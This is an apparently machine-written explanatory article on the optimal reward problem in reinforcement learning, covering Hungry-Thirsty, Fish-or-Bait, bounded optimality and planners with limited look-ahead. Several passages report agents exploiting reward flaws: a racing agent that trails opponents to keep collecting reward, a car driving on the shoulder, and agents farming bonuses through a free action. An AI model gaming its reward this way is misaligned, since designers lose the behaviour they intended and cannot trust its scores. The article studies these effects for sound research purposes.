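# The optimal reward problem: why an agent's reward can differ from its designer's objective

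## The reward that trains an agent and the objective that judges it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Designers usually reward the agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads a given agent, in a given environment, to behave in the way that scores best on the designer's fixed objective. For an agent with limited powers, this reward often differs from the objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed the problem in this form with natural selection in the designer's place, and Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applied it to a human designer who builds a single agent.

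### A chess player in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A program that learns to play chess is an example of an agent. The state is the situation the agent faces, which in chess is the board position when it is the agent's turn. An action is one of its legal moves. A policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, possibly with randomness. After each action, the environment, which in chess includes the opponent, returns a new state and a reward. The obvious reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end of the game.

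The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total of the rewards still to come, not just the reward for the next move. Most algorithms discount that total by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Singh and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a win forty moves away counts for about two thirds of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end, and it also makes the agent somewhat favour earlier rewards over later ones.

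Q-learning, the algorithm in many of the experiments on this subject, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. When the agent has acted, received reward r and landed in state s′, it revises the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

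The new estimate mixes the old one with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b available next. The learning rate α sets the proportions. The agent usually plays the move with the highest entry, but occasionally plays a random one to learn about alternatives.

Suppose every entry starts at zero and α is 0.1. The first time the agent wins, the entry for the winning move rises to 0.1 and no other entry changes. The move before that one gains only when the agent passes the same way again, and then by 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. News of the victory creeps backwards one move per visit. (No computer can hold a table of all chess positions, so programs for the full game estimate the values with a neural network or some other approximation. A reward that comes only at the end remains an awkward thing to learn from.)

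Some agents instead plan using a model of their environment, which in chess consists of the rules and some assumption about the opponent's replies. Such an agent simulates sequences of moves, adds up the reward along each, and plays the first move of the best sequence. Its planning depth is the number of steps it looks ahead. If the end of the game lies beyond that depth, the reward for every sequence adds up to zero, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

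### One function, two jobs

In the standard set-up, the designer writes a single reward function, which Sorg points out has two uses. The first is to evaluate the agent, so that a chess program is better than another if it collects more of this reward. The second is to guide the agent, since the same rewards go into its table or planner and so determine which moves it makes. The designer can instead use separate functions for these purposes, with an objective reward for judging the agent's behaviour and an agent reward for the agent to learn or plan with.

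In Sorg's chess example, the designer's only goal is for the agent to win as often as possible. But a reward for winning alone is sparse, so a planner needs a lot of computation to reach it and a learner has trouble using it. The designer might therefore also reward the agent for taking the opposing queen. A shallow planner can reach queen captures far more often than checkmates, and a learner encounters them long before it has learned how to finish a game.

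The standard advice in reinforcement learning is to reward only the designer's actual goal. In chess, that means rewarding only wins, because an agent rewarded for subgoals may find ways to achieve them and lose the game. If a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and capturing the opponent's queen 0.1, with no discounting, a perfect maximiser would give up as much as five percentage points of its chance of winning to capture the queen. With a bonus of 3, it would deliberately lose a won game to capture her. It might even let the opponent promote pawns so that it could capture more queens.

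But the advice and the example concern different agents. The perfect maximiser doesn't need the bonus, since it can already find the winning moves, and the bonus can only make it play worse. A planner that sees four moves ahead plays more or less at random without the bonus until the end is near. With the bonus, it will sometimes grab a queen it should have left alone, but it may still win more games overall. Counting wins would show whether it does, and the result depends on the agent, the opponent and the size of the bonus.

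Large projects have faced the same choice and made it differently. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) collects several cases. DeepMind's Go program learned from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the game ended, though it also used a powerful tree search. OpenAI's team for the video game Dota used a weighted sum of many game signals, drawn up by experts on the game. When the team trained an agent on winning and losing alone, training ran about ten times slower and partly stalled midway. This is a single comparison, mainly of speed, but it shows that the reward that defines success can be a poor one to learn from.

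Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo illustrates the opposite hazard. It earned reward for progress around the track, and it learned to stay behind fast opponents and keep collecting that reward, because overtaking risked a crash. The developers noticed the problem only because they were judging the agent by whether it won races, not by the reward it was learning from. They were already using a second function that they had not written down. They then added a reward for passing other cars.

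### Where the reward comes from

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends back states and rewards. The rewards come from a critic, which scores the agent's behaviour and is drawn as part of the environment. This makes the reward look like a fact about the world that the designer should not change, like the rules of chess.

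Singh and colleagues consider the picture seriously misleading for animals, because the world around an animal contains no rewards. When an animal eats a berry, its own nervous system produces the reward signal, for instance in the dopamine system. They therefore divide the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the animal. The internal environment is everything within the animal except the part that learns and decides, so it includes the senses, the muscles, the state of hunger and the critic. Only the part that learns and decides is the agent in the reinforcement learning sense. It decides to reach for the berry, and the muscles, which are part of its environment, do the reaching. The reward thus comes from inside the animal but from outside the learner, which cannot rewrite it.

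A follow-up article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, connects this to the distinction psychologists make between a reward, which is the object or event that an animal comes back for, and a reward signal, which is the activity of the neurons that respond to it. The number r in the Q-learning rule corresponds to the reward signal.

Sorg observes that a ready-made critic rarely exists in an agent's surroundings, so the designer has to build one. Even when some outside signal is available, treating it as reward is a design decision. In a chess program, for example, a programmer writes the code that gives +1 for checkmate. The reward function is a component of the agent, like its sensors or its learning rate, and the designer may set it to whatever serves the design objective.

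Mathewson points out a problem with moving the reward from the environment into each agent, which is that researchers lose the common scale they used to compare agents. This is a fair objection to having only an internal reward. It doesn't apply when there is also an objective reward outside the agent, because researchers can use that as the common scale.

### Built-in reward and learned value

The chess program might come to seek out the enemy queen for either of two reasons, and an onlooker might see the same moves in both cases. The designer may have put a reward for the capture into the program's critic. This is a primary reward, which is there before any learning. Or the critic may reward only winning, and the program may have learned over many games that positions without the opposing queen tend to end in wins, so its estimates for those positions have risen. These higher estimates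 are learned values, which predict primary reward to come.

Singh and colleagues match these to two terms from the study of animals. Primary rewards are those that evolution has built in because they bear on reproduction. Secondary rewards are things that have become rewarding during an animal's life because they predict primary ones, and they correspond to a reinforcement learner's value function. A secondary reward gradually stops being rewarding if the primary reward no longer follows it, which gives a test for telling the two apart. If capturing queens no longer led to wins, the second chess program would gradually stop trying to capture them, while the first would continue for as long as its critic rewarded the captures.

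Psychologists had to apply this sort of test to curiosity. Clark Hull's influential twentieth-century drive theory traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and pain, either directly or through secondary reinforcement. On that account, an animal explores because exploring has led to food. Singh and colleagues review evidence against this. Under some conditions, hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. Most importantly, the chance to explore continues to motivate animals without being paired again with food or relief, whereas a secondary reward would lose its effect. Most psychologists concluded that the urge is built in. Exploration helps animals survive, but they do not need to learn this to want to explore.

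The designer of a reward therefore decides what the agent will seek before it has any experience, and leaves the rest to learning. Singh and colleagues propose that built-in reward should capture what holds across all the environments an agent might face, and learned value should capture what is specific to the one it is in. For example, an animal's built-in reward can reflect the fact that eating relieves hunger everywhere, but each animal has to learn where the food is.

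### Should the agent's reward equal the designer's objective?

Designers conventionally give the agent their own objective as its reward. The great advantage is simplicity, since a designer who has written down what counts as success does not have to invent, test and defend a second function. Sorg grants that using a different reward complicates design, so the gain has to be worth the trouble.

The argument for the conventional answer is that an agent that maximised its expected return would, if given the objective as its reward, do as well on that objective as any agent could, so other rewards could at best equal it. This is correct for such an agent, but practical agents are bounded, meaning that limits of computation, memory, perception, knowledge or learning time keep them from behaving optimally. The best reward for a bounded agent is the one that produces the best behaviour it can attain.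 *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) reasons from this that a designer may want a reward whose optimal policy is wrong by the designer's own standards, because the policy that a limited agent reaches under it is better.

The same question arises in evolution, where the objective is fitness, or expected reproductive success. An animal cannot observe its own fitness during its life, so it has had to evolve desires for other things.

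All of this assumes that the designer knows the objective. Much of the worry about rewards in artificial intelligence concerns designers who do not know it or cannot put it into a formula. Sorg gives the example of a designer who penalises a self-driving car for crashing and rewards it for arriving, then finds it driving on the shoulder because the reward did not penalise that. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, study failures of this type, in which a reward that worked in the situations the designer had in mind leads to bad behaviour in a new one, such as on an unfamiliar kind of terrain. They propose that the agent treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a complete statement of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise begins with preferences too complex to specify exactly, so that the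 agent optimises a proxy.

In those cases the gap between the agent's reward and the designer's wishes is a mistake worth fixing, but in the optimal reward problem it is deliberate. The designer who adds a bonus for capturing the queen knows that only winning counts, can count the wins, and will withdraw the bonus if the agent wins less often. A designer may also know the objective but be unable to convey it to the agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which studies the claim that reward can express any goal, allows for a designer who observes more than the agent does.

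Real projects often have both problems at once. Sony's developers adjusted their reward partly because the agent learned badly from it and partly because racing etiquette, which they also wanted the agent to respect, can't be stated precisely. The experiments on optimal rewards avoid mixing the two problems by using objectives that a computer can tally, such as how much food a simulated animal eats in its lifetime.

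## The optimal reward problem stated formally

When a computer can tally the objective, a designer can choose the agent's reward by trial. Suppose the designer of the chess program that looks four moves ahead considers three rewards: one for winning alone, one that adds 0.1 for capturing the queen, and one that adds 3 for capturing the queen. The designer builds a version of the program for each reward, has each version play several thousand games against the same opponent, and keeps the reward whose version won most often. The optimal reward problem generalizes this choice.

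### The definition

Sorg writes the problem in one line:

R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[ U_O(h) ], where h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩

The environment M determines the probability of each possible next observation, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest action. The agent G determines the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. G can be a learning algorithm, because what such an algorithm has learned depends on what has happened to it. G(R) is the same agent with R as its reward function.

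When G(R) runs in M, the two produce a history h, the full record of observations and actions. Both the agent and the environment can behave randomly, so the same pair can produce many different histories. The notation h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ means that h is drawn from the pair's probability distribution over histories. U_O(h) is the objective return, the designer's score for the whole history, and E[ ] is the average of that score over all possible histories. 𝓡 is the search set, the reward functions the designer may choose from. The operator argmax picks the member of this set with the highest average score, which is called R*. In the chess example, a history is a long series of games, the objective return is the number of wins, and the search set has three members.

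The candidate R appears on the right-hand side only inside G(R). It shapes the agent's behaviour and has no part in the scoring.

Sorg splits the designer's score into an objective reward R_O, which assigns a number to each step, and an accumulation rule, which combines those numbers into one, for instance as a sum, an average or a discounted sum. The agent has its own accumulation rule, which need not match the designer's. For example, researchers often train Q-learning agents on discounted reward but judge them by the undiscounted total, because Q-learning needs discounting to converge in many environments. An agent given R_O unchanged may therefore still have a slightly different goal from its designer's.

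The search set has to be limited because, as Sorg points out, nobody can search through all possible reward functions. An unlimited set would also let the designer write the entire solution into the reward, leaving the agent nothing to work out. For any policy, some reward function gives 0 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. With that reward, a planner that looks only one step ahead will follow the policy exactly. The experiments use small sets, such as rewards that depend only on whether a simulated animal is hungry or thirsty.

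### One environment or many

The original definition by Singh and colleagues averages over a distribution of environments as well as over histories, since animals of the same species are born in different places. Sorg's version has only one environment, but the two are equivalent. Imagine an environment M that begins by drawing one of the original environments at random, with the original probabilities, and from then on behaves exactly like the one it drew. The agent doesn't see the draw and can learn the result only from what it observes. The average score in M is then

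E[ U_O(h) ] = Σ_E P(E) · E[ U_O(h) | E ]

where P(E) is the probability of drawing environment E. This is the average over the original distribution. With two equally likely environments, the draw is the toss of a coin. A reward that earns 10 in one and 2 in the other scores 6 under either description.

It also beats a reward that earns 5 in both. Because the definition ranks rewards by their average result, an optimal reward can work badly for an agent in some of the environments it might face. A designer who wants to avoid this has to build that preference into U_O, for example by penalizing low results more heavily.

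### The guarantee

Let J(R) be the average score that reward R produces. By definition, the optimal reward R* maximizes J over the search set, so if the set contains the objective reward R_O, then J(R*) ≥ J(R_O). The agent with the optimal reward then does at least as well by the designer's standard as the same agent with the designer's own reward.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent, which need not be rational or even able to learn, and it holds whether or not the two accumulation rules match. It does require the set to have a best member, which a finite set always has. The two sides are equal when no candidate beats R_O, for example when the agent already maximises the designer's score perfectly.

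The guarantee is easy to obtain because it is weak. It leaves open whether the gain is large, small or zero, which only experiments can show. It also applies to true averages, while a designer has only estimates from a limited number of runs. With thousands of candidates, the one with the highest estimate may have ranked first partly by luck.

Metoyer (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. The experiment used small grid worlds with keys and doors, and searched for bonuses to add to the task reward for seeing a new view, picking something up, putting it down, and operating a door or box. Metoyer scored each candidate by the agent's average success rate during training, with three training runs on each of two tasks. The leading candidate from one search method scored 0.707 at first, but only 0.587 when re-tested with ten fresh runs per task. The other two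 finalists from that method also fell. Luck in the first round would explain this, but Metoyer leaves the cause open because three finalists from a second method, random sampling, rose when re-tested. In either case, it is sensible to run the finalists again and include R_O among them.

The guarantee also covers only the environment M in which the designer compared the rewards. Metoyer changed one of the two worlds by adding a free action that let the agent collect the bonuses without doing anything useful, then retrained the agent there on a reward that the search had selected. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents trained on the task reward alone had reached in the same world with different random seeds.

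### Hungry-Thirsty: a penalty for something the objective ignores

Singh and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that the two sides of the inequality can differ, using a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid. Barriers divide the grid into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions vary between lifetimes but not within one. The animal can move in four directions, eat and drink. After eating, it is free of hunger for one step. Each such step adds one to its fitness, which is the designer's objective here, while drinking adds nothing to fitness.

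Thirst matters only because a thirsty animal cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, or after ten steps on average. To do well, the animal therefore has to travel back and forth between the food and the water, even though only the food adds to its fitness.

The animal used Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so a reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions. For each one, they tried several learning rates and rates of random exploration and kept the best result, so that no function scored poorly just because the learning settings suited another one better.

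The best reward gave the animal −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was neither, and 1.0 when it was only thirsty. The animal is hungry most of the time, so the first two values matter most. Their difference, 0.04, is in effect a penalty for thirst.

Singh and colleagues then grouped all the candidates by the size of this penalty and compared the best fitness in each group. It peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell on both sides. Every reward that beat the best of those ignoring thirst included some penalty for it. Some rewards kept the animal free of thirst for much more of its life than the best reward did, but it ate less because not being thirsty was so rewarding that it interfered with eating.

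The penalty is useful because it arrives early and often. If only eating brings reward, the animal has to discover by chance that a drink followed by a long walk ends in a meal. With the penalty, drinking increases the reward at once. The reward doesn't specify where the water is, so each animal has to learn that.

### Ruling out a mere change of scale

The comparison would be unfair if the thirst-blind rewards had lost for a technical reason. Some changes to a reward function affect how an agent learns without changing its goal. For example, adding a constant c to the reward at every step of a fixed-length lifetime changes the total for every possible history by the same amount. The ranking of histories stays the same, but a Q-learner will behave differently.

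The reason lies in the starting values of its table. With reward r + c, the target of the Q-learning update is r + c + γ max Q. If we write every entry as Q = Q′ + c/(1 − γ), the constants cancel, leaving the ordinary update for Q′ with the original reward r. The constant c then affects only the starting values. If Q starts at zero, Q′ starts at −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.05 from every reward has the same effect as starting every entry at +5. A negative constant therefore makes the agent start with a high estimate for every action. Each estimate falls as the agent tries that action, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried and explores more systematically.

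Multiplying every reward by a positive constant matters less. If the table starts at zero, all its entries scale by that constant, so the highest-valued action in each state stays the same.

Singh and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the rewards that ignored thirst into two classes. The simple ones gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise. The broader class allowed any two values, one for each condition, and so included shifted and rescaled versions of the objective. The best simple reward did very poorly, presumably because it could never go negative and so could not produce this kind of exploration. Comparing the thirst penalty with that reward alone would therefore overstate the penalty's benefit. But the best reward overall also beat the best of the broader class, so shifting or rescaling the objective cannot explain its advantage.

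### Fish-or-Bait: when the best reward reverses the designer's ranking

In Hungry-Thirsty, the best reward adds something to the objective but still favours eating. Sorg built another six-by-six grid, called Fish-or-Bait, to see how far an optimal reward could depart from the designer's values. One corner has an endless supply of worms, which the agent can eat on the spot. Another has an endless supply of fish, but the agent must bring a worm to catch one. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0, and the score is the total over the agent's lifetime.

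Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing requires the agent to pick up a worm, carry it around the barriers without eating it, eat a fish and go back for another worm. Sorg varied the lifetime, or horizon, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length. Each reward assigned one number to having just eaten a fish, one to having just eaten a worm, and one to all other times. The agent was again a Q-learner, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, and it acted randomly one time in ten.

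Sorg also tested rewards that added a constant c to the designer's values, giving 1.0 + c for a fish, 0.04 + c for a worm and c otherwise, and chose the best c for each horizon. The optimal reward did better at every horizon, though the difference was small up to 25,000 steps. At a horizon of 26,000 steps, agents with the optimal reward switched from worms to fish, and their lead grew sharply. Agents with the shifted values switched only at 40,000 steps, and at longer horizons they trailed by a roughly constant 450 points.

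The values that the search found fall into three bands:

| Horizon in steps | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small and positive | None | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and over | Strongly negative | Positive | Fish |

In the middle band, the best reward penalizes the agent for catching a fish, even though the designer values a fish at twenty-five times a worm. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If its life is shorter than that, it will never master fishing, so the reward for a fish hardly matters. If it lives for 20,000 steps, for example, it could learn, but it would not have enough time left to make up for what it lost while learning. The designer therefore gets a higher total from an agent that never takes up fishing, and the penalty keeps it from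 doing so.

The last band has the opposite problem. The agent can eat a worm whenever it holds one, and the objective gives it 0.04 for doing so. The optimal reward penalizes eating worms, which stops the agent from eating its bait on the way to the fish.

Eating a worm on every step earns 0.04 × 26,000 = 1,040 points by the time the agent should switch to fishing. An agent that starts fishing after 12,000 steps has 14,000 left, so to match that total it must earn about 0.074 points a step, or catch a fish every 13 or 14 steps. At that rate, the 450 points that separate the two agents at long horizons equal about 6,000 steps of fishing. If the agent with the shifted objective takes 18,000 steps to learn instead of 12,000, it breaks even at about 39,000 steps, close to the 40,000 that Sorg observed. By this rough calculation, the optimal reward helped mostly because it cut the time needed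 to learn to fish by about a third.

Reversing the designer's ranking improved the designer's score only slightly. In the middle band of horizons, the agent eats worms under both kinds of reward, and the scores are close. The large gains come at longer horizons, where the optimal reward ranks fish above worms, as the designer does. The experiment still shows that the best reward need not preserve the designer's ranking of outcomes.

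### What the best reward depends on

The optimal reward depends on the environment, the objective and the agent, since all three appear in the definition. Sorg uses the horizon to show the first two. A lifetime of 26,000 steps can mean that food stops appearing after that time, which is a fact about the environment, or that the designer stops counting, which is a fact about the objective. The histories and scores are the same in both cases, so the two readings are not separate evidence. The rough rate above illustrates the role of the objective separately. If the designer valued a fish at 0.5, fishing would earn about 0.037 a step, less than eating worms, and no lifetime would be long enough to justify it.

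To test how the optimal reward depends on the agent, Sorg changed how often the agent acted at random and kept the designer's values and the grid the same. Any random action on the way to the fish might be to eat the worm, so fishing is harder to learn for an agent that acts at random more often. The more often the agent acted at random, the longer its life had to be before the optimal reward favoured fishing.

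In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with lifetimes of 200 steps. They tested 5,196 reward functions on Q-learners with different discount factors and learning rates, and on several agents with neural networks. Some rewards that did well with one setting did badly with another. When they ranked the rewards by performance, the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

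Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the same task. By their count, 68 per cent of the experts overfitted the reward to the algorithm or settings they had picked, and 53 per cent wrote a reward whose optimal policy was not the behaviour they intended.

Under the optimal reward problem, neither figure is a failure in itself. An optimal reward is meant to fit one particular agent, and if that agent is limited, the policy that is optimal under the reward may well be wrong by the designer's objective. But a designer who changes the learning rate or gives the agent more time to learn has a new optimal reward problem, which the old reward may solve poorly. Booth and colleagues point out that overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because a reward tuned to one algorithm puts the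 others at a disadvantage.

### The cost of the search

The definition compares finished agents and does not count the computation used to find the reward. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent lives for 75,000 steps, so simulating one lifetime for each of the 3,240 candidate rewards takes 243 million steps, without repeating any. Metoyer's search took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each. A designer with that much computation might do better to keep the objective as the reward and give the agent more time to learn or a larger planner.

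Sorg acknowledges this and leaves the comparison to future work, along with the computation needed to evaluate a complicated reward at every step. The researchers who introduced the problem later made the comparison an aim of a research project. In the project's abstract, published on Grantome, they promised agents that would outperform those with conventional rewards even after counting the resources needed to find the optimal rewards. The summary of results on the same page describes rewards for sequences of tasks and for several agents at once, but does not account for those resources.

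The computation needed to find a good reward is easiest to justify when many agents will use the same reward. A reward found by evolution can serve every later member of a species, and a manufacturer can search once in simulation and then sell a million robots with small processors. For a single agent with a single task, the search has to use much less computation than trying thousands of lifetimes, which is one reason researchers developed ways to adjust the reward while the agent is learning.

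### More than one optimal reward

There are usually many optimal reward functions, although the notation R* suggests only one. Doubling every reward leaves a planner's choices unchanged, so if R is optimal for it, 2R is too. Singh and colleagues use this fact to shorten a search in their follow-up article, where they test only the relative sizes of two reward terms. Rewards for situations that the agent never reaches, or cannot influence, don't affect its choices either.

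This limits what can be inferred from the exact reward values. In Hungry-Thirsty, the best reward gives the animal 1.0 for a meal that leaves it thirsty and 0.5 for one that doesn't. Thirst returns after a meal by chance, so the animal cannot act on this difference, and the higher value does not show that thirst after meals is good for it. The thirst penalty deserves more confidence, because Singh and colleagues checked how fitness varied across the whole range of penalties instead of relying on the single best reward. They also say they are not interested in absolute optimality, only in whether one reward gives an advantage over another.

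### When the designer cannot score the result

To solve the problem, the designer must be able to score what each candidate reward function produces, even if the score depends on things the agent cannot observe.

If the designer can write down only an approximation of the objective, as in the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the search will maximise that approximation. The chosen reward is still guaranteed to do at least as well as the approximate objective would if used as the reward, but only as measured by the approximation, and the designer may not like the result. A wide search could even make the result worse, since it favours any reward whose behaviour exploits an error in the scoring.

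Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence of the designer's objective, and they consider the environment the designer wrote it for. In their work, as in the optimal reward problem, a reward makes sense only together with the setting the designer chose it for.

Designers who cannot write a formula may still be able to say which of two histories they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. In a trial, 11 people chose among rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, and with access to the measure they picked a reward that trained a good agent 41 per cent more often. The trial was small, but it suggests that checking rewards against human preferences can eliminate bad ones. Such a check would also reject some good ones. In Fish-or-Bait, with a lifetime of 20,000 steps, the best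 reward ranks a fish below a worm, and a designer who compared that ranking with their own would reject the reward. They would discover the mistake only by running the agent and adding up its score.

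## Agent limits that a different reward can offset

A perfect maximiser gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective, so a different reward can help only by making up for something the agent cannot do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) call this mitigation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. The designer chooses a reward that recovers part of the performance lost to the agent's limit.

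A different reward can help even if the agent maximises it poorly, as long as the resulting behaviour scores better on the designer's objective than when the agent is given that objective as its reward. This matters because, as Sorg remarks, an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too.

### Food at the far end of a corridor

An invented example shows how this can happen. An agent lives in a corridor of five cells, with food at one end. When it reaches the food, it eats, and new food appears at the other end, four steps away. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall uses up a turn without moving it. The designer wants the agent to eat as many meals as possible, so the ideal is one meal every four steps.

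Suppose the agent is rewarded only for eating and plans d steps ahead. If food is within d steps, it walks straight there. If not, every plan has a total reward of zero, so it moves at random. A random walker that starts at the wall takes n(n + 1) steps on average to get n cells away. The agent must get 4 − d cells from the wall before the food is in range, and then it walks the last d cells, so a meal takes (4 − d)(5 − d) + d steps on average.

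The designer can add a small reward for entering a cell and make that reward larger the longer the agent has been away from the cell. Once the agent has crossed the corridor, it has always visited the cell behind it more recently than the cell ahead, so moving forward earns the larger reward. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore walks straight to the other end.

| Planning depth | Steps per meal, reward for food only | Steps per meal, with the added reward | Steps saved |
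|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The added reward makes up for the agent's limited look-ahead at depths 1 to 3. It can't help at depth 0, because the agent doesn't use reward to choose its actions, and it isn't needed at depth 4, because the agent can see the food from anywhere.

The added reward doesn't specify where the food is, but it suits this corridor because the food always appears in the cell the agent left longest ago. If the food stayed in one place, the same reward would be useless, and if it were large, it would draw the agent away from the food.

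### Four agents

Sorg generalises the comparison by letting the designer choose both the reward and the rest of the agent, such as its planning depth, learning rate or algorithm. The available computer restricts the second choice to a bounded set of agents. Without that restriction, the designer could pick any rule that turns a history into actions, and the best such rule is an unbounded agent. This agent makes the best possible use of what it has observed, but it is not all-knowing.

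This gives four agents. The step counts in the table are for the corridor, with a computer that can plan at most two steps ahead.

| | Best agent the computer can run | Best agent without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A: 8 steps per meal | B: 4 steps per meal |
| Best reward in the search set | C: 4 steps per meal | D: 4 steps per meal |

In terms of performance, A ≤ B ≤ D and A ≤ C ≤ D. Moving right widens the choice of agents and moving down widens the choice of rewards, and a wider choice cannot make the best option worse. B and D perform equally well because a different reward cannot improve an unbounded agent's performance.

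Sorg's main claim is that C is strictly better than A for many environments and limits. C closes the whole gap between A and B in the corridor, but only part of it in general.

Whether an agent is bounded also depends on its environment. A planner that looks four steps ahead is effectively unbounded in this corridor but badly limited in chess.

### Bounded optimality

The idea of judging an agent against what its computer can do is older than the optimal reward problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed it in 1995 as a foundation for artificial intelligence. They start from the classical standard of perfect rationality, which picks the best of all possible rules f for turning observations into actions:

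f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

Here V(f, E) is the expected utility of following rule f in a set of environments E. The trouble is that computing the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move in every position, but it would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over programs instead:

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

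L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run. A program that solves this problem is bounded-optimal. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions. Nobody knows which one it is, but the machine can run it, whereas no machine can run the perfectly rational player.

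They also prove results for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail before the next letter arrives. Three decision rules in one of their examples take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the answer is due within 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second rule, because the 7-second rule's better answer would come too late to count.

In this theory, as in the optimal reward problem, the utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain it. A bounded-optimal program may therefore try to maximise a reward that differs from the designer's, or use no reward at all. Agent C in Sorg's table is the best only among agents that try to maximise some reward, so on the same machine it can do no better than Russell and Subramanian's best program.

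### A planner that looks too few steps ahead

Sorg and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether a different reward can mitigate an agent's limits. In the first four, the score was the average number of meals per step over a very long run, so a reward that only sped up learning would gain almost nothing. In Hungry-Thirsty and Fish-or-Bait, by contrast, the agent's main limit was the time it had to learn. They built the environments for the first four experiments to expose particular limits, so the results show that mitigation is possible but not how common it is.

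The first environment is a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one row, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two rows. The agent always sees the worm, but from some positions it has to plan eight steps ahead for the plan to include a reward for eating. The researchers varied the agent's planning depth from 0 to 9.

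The search can combine two terms, the reward for eating and a recency feature. The recency feature is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Its value is 0 for an action repeated immediately, 0.5 for one last taken two steps ago, and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago. With a positive weight on this feature, an agent that sees no worm within range keeps moving to neglected parts of the grid instead of wandering at random. This incentive doesn't fade over time, which matters because the worm keeps moving.

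The pattern was the same as in the corridor. The best reward made no difference at depth 0 or at depth 8 and above, and it helped most at middle depths. In some cases, an agent with the best reward did at least as well as one that used the objective reward and planned two steps further. The researchers chose each reward on runs of 10,000 steps and then evaluated it over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the gain.

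### An agent that cannot see the food

In the second experiment, the agent could plan without a depth limit but saw the worm only when standing on it. It also treated its current observation as a complete description of its situation, so it had no record of which dead ends it had checked since its last meal.

With the objective reward, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. It averaged 0.0000086 meals per step, or fewer than two in a run of 200,000 steps, against 0.0060 for random movement. Its model predicted that food might be nearby, so it searched the same place again and again. The worm doesn't move until the agent eats it, so an agent searching the wrong dead end can keep searching it indefinitely, while a random agent eventually wanders out.

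In the best reward the researchers found, eating had a weight of 0.147 and recency had a weight of 0.989. The recency term had to be large to outweigh the model's false predictions of food. With this reward, the agent averaged 0.0745 meals per step, or about one every 13 steps. An unbounded agent, which kept track of where the worm could still be, averaged 0.1153, or about one every 9 steps.

The reward thus recovered about two thirds of what the agent had lost to the limit, but it also gave the agent a form of memory, which was its main shortage. To compute the recency feature, the program has to store when the agent last took each action in each state. The two agents therefore did not have equal resources, although storing one number per action and state still takes far less computation than planning over every possible belief about the worm's position.

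### An agent with a wrong model

The third experiment used a grid called the Dark Room. The worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. A dark room in the centre has two cells, which the agent's location sensor cannot tell apart.

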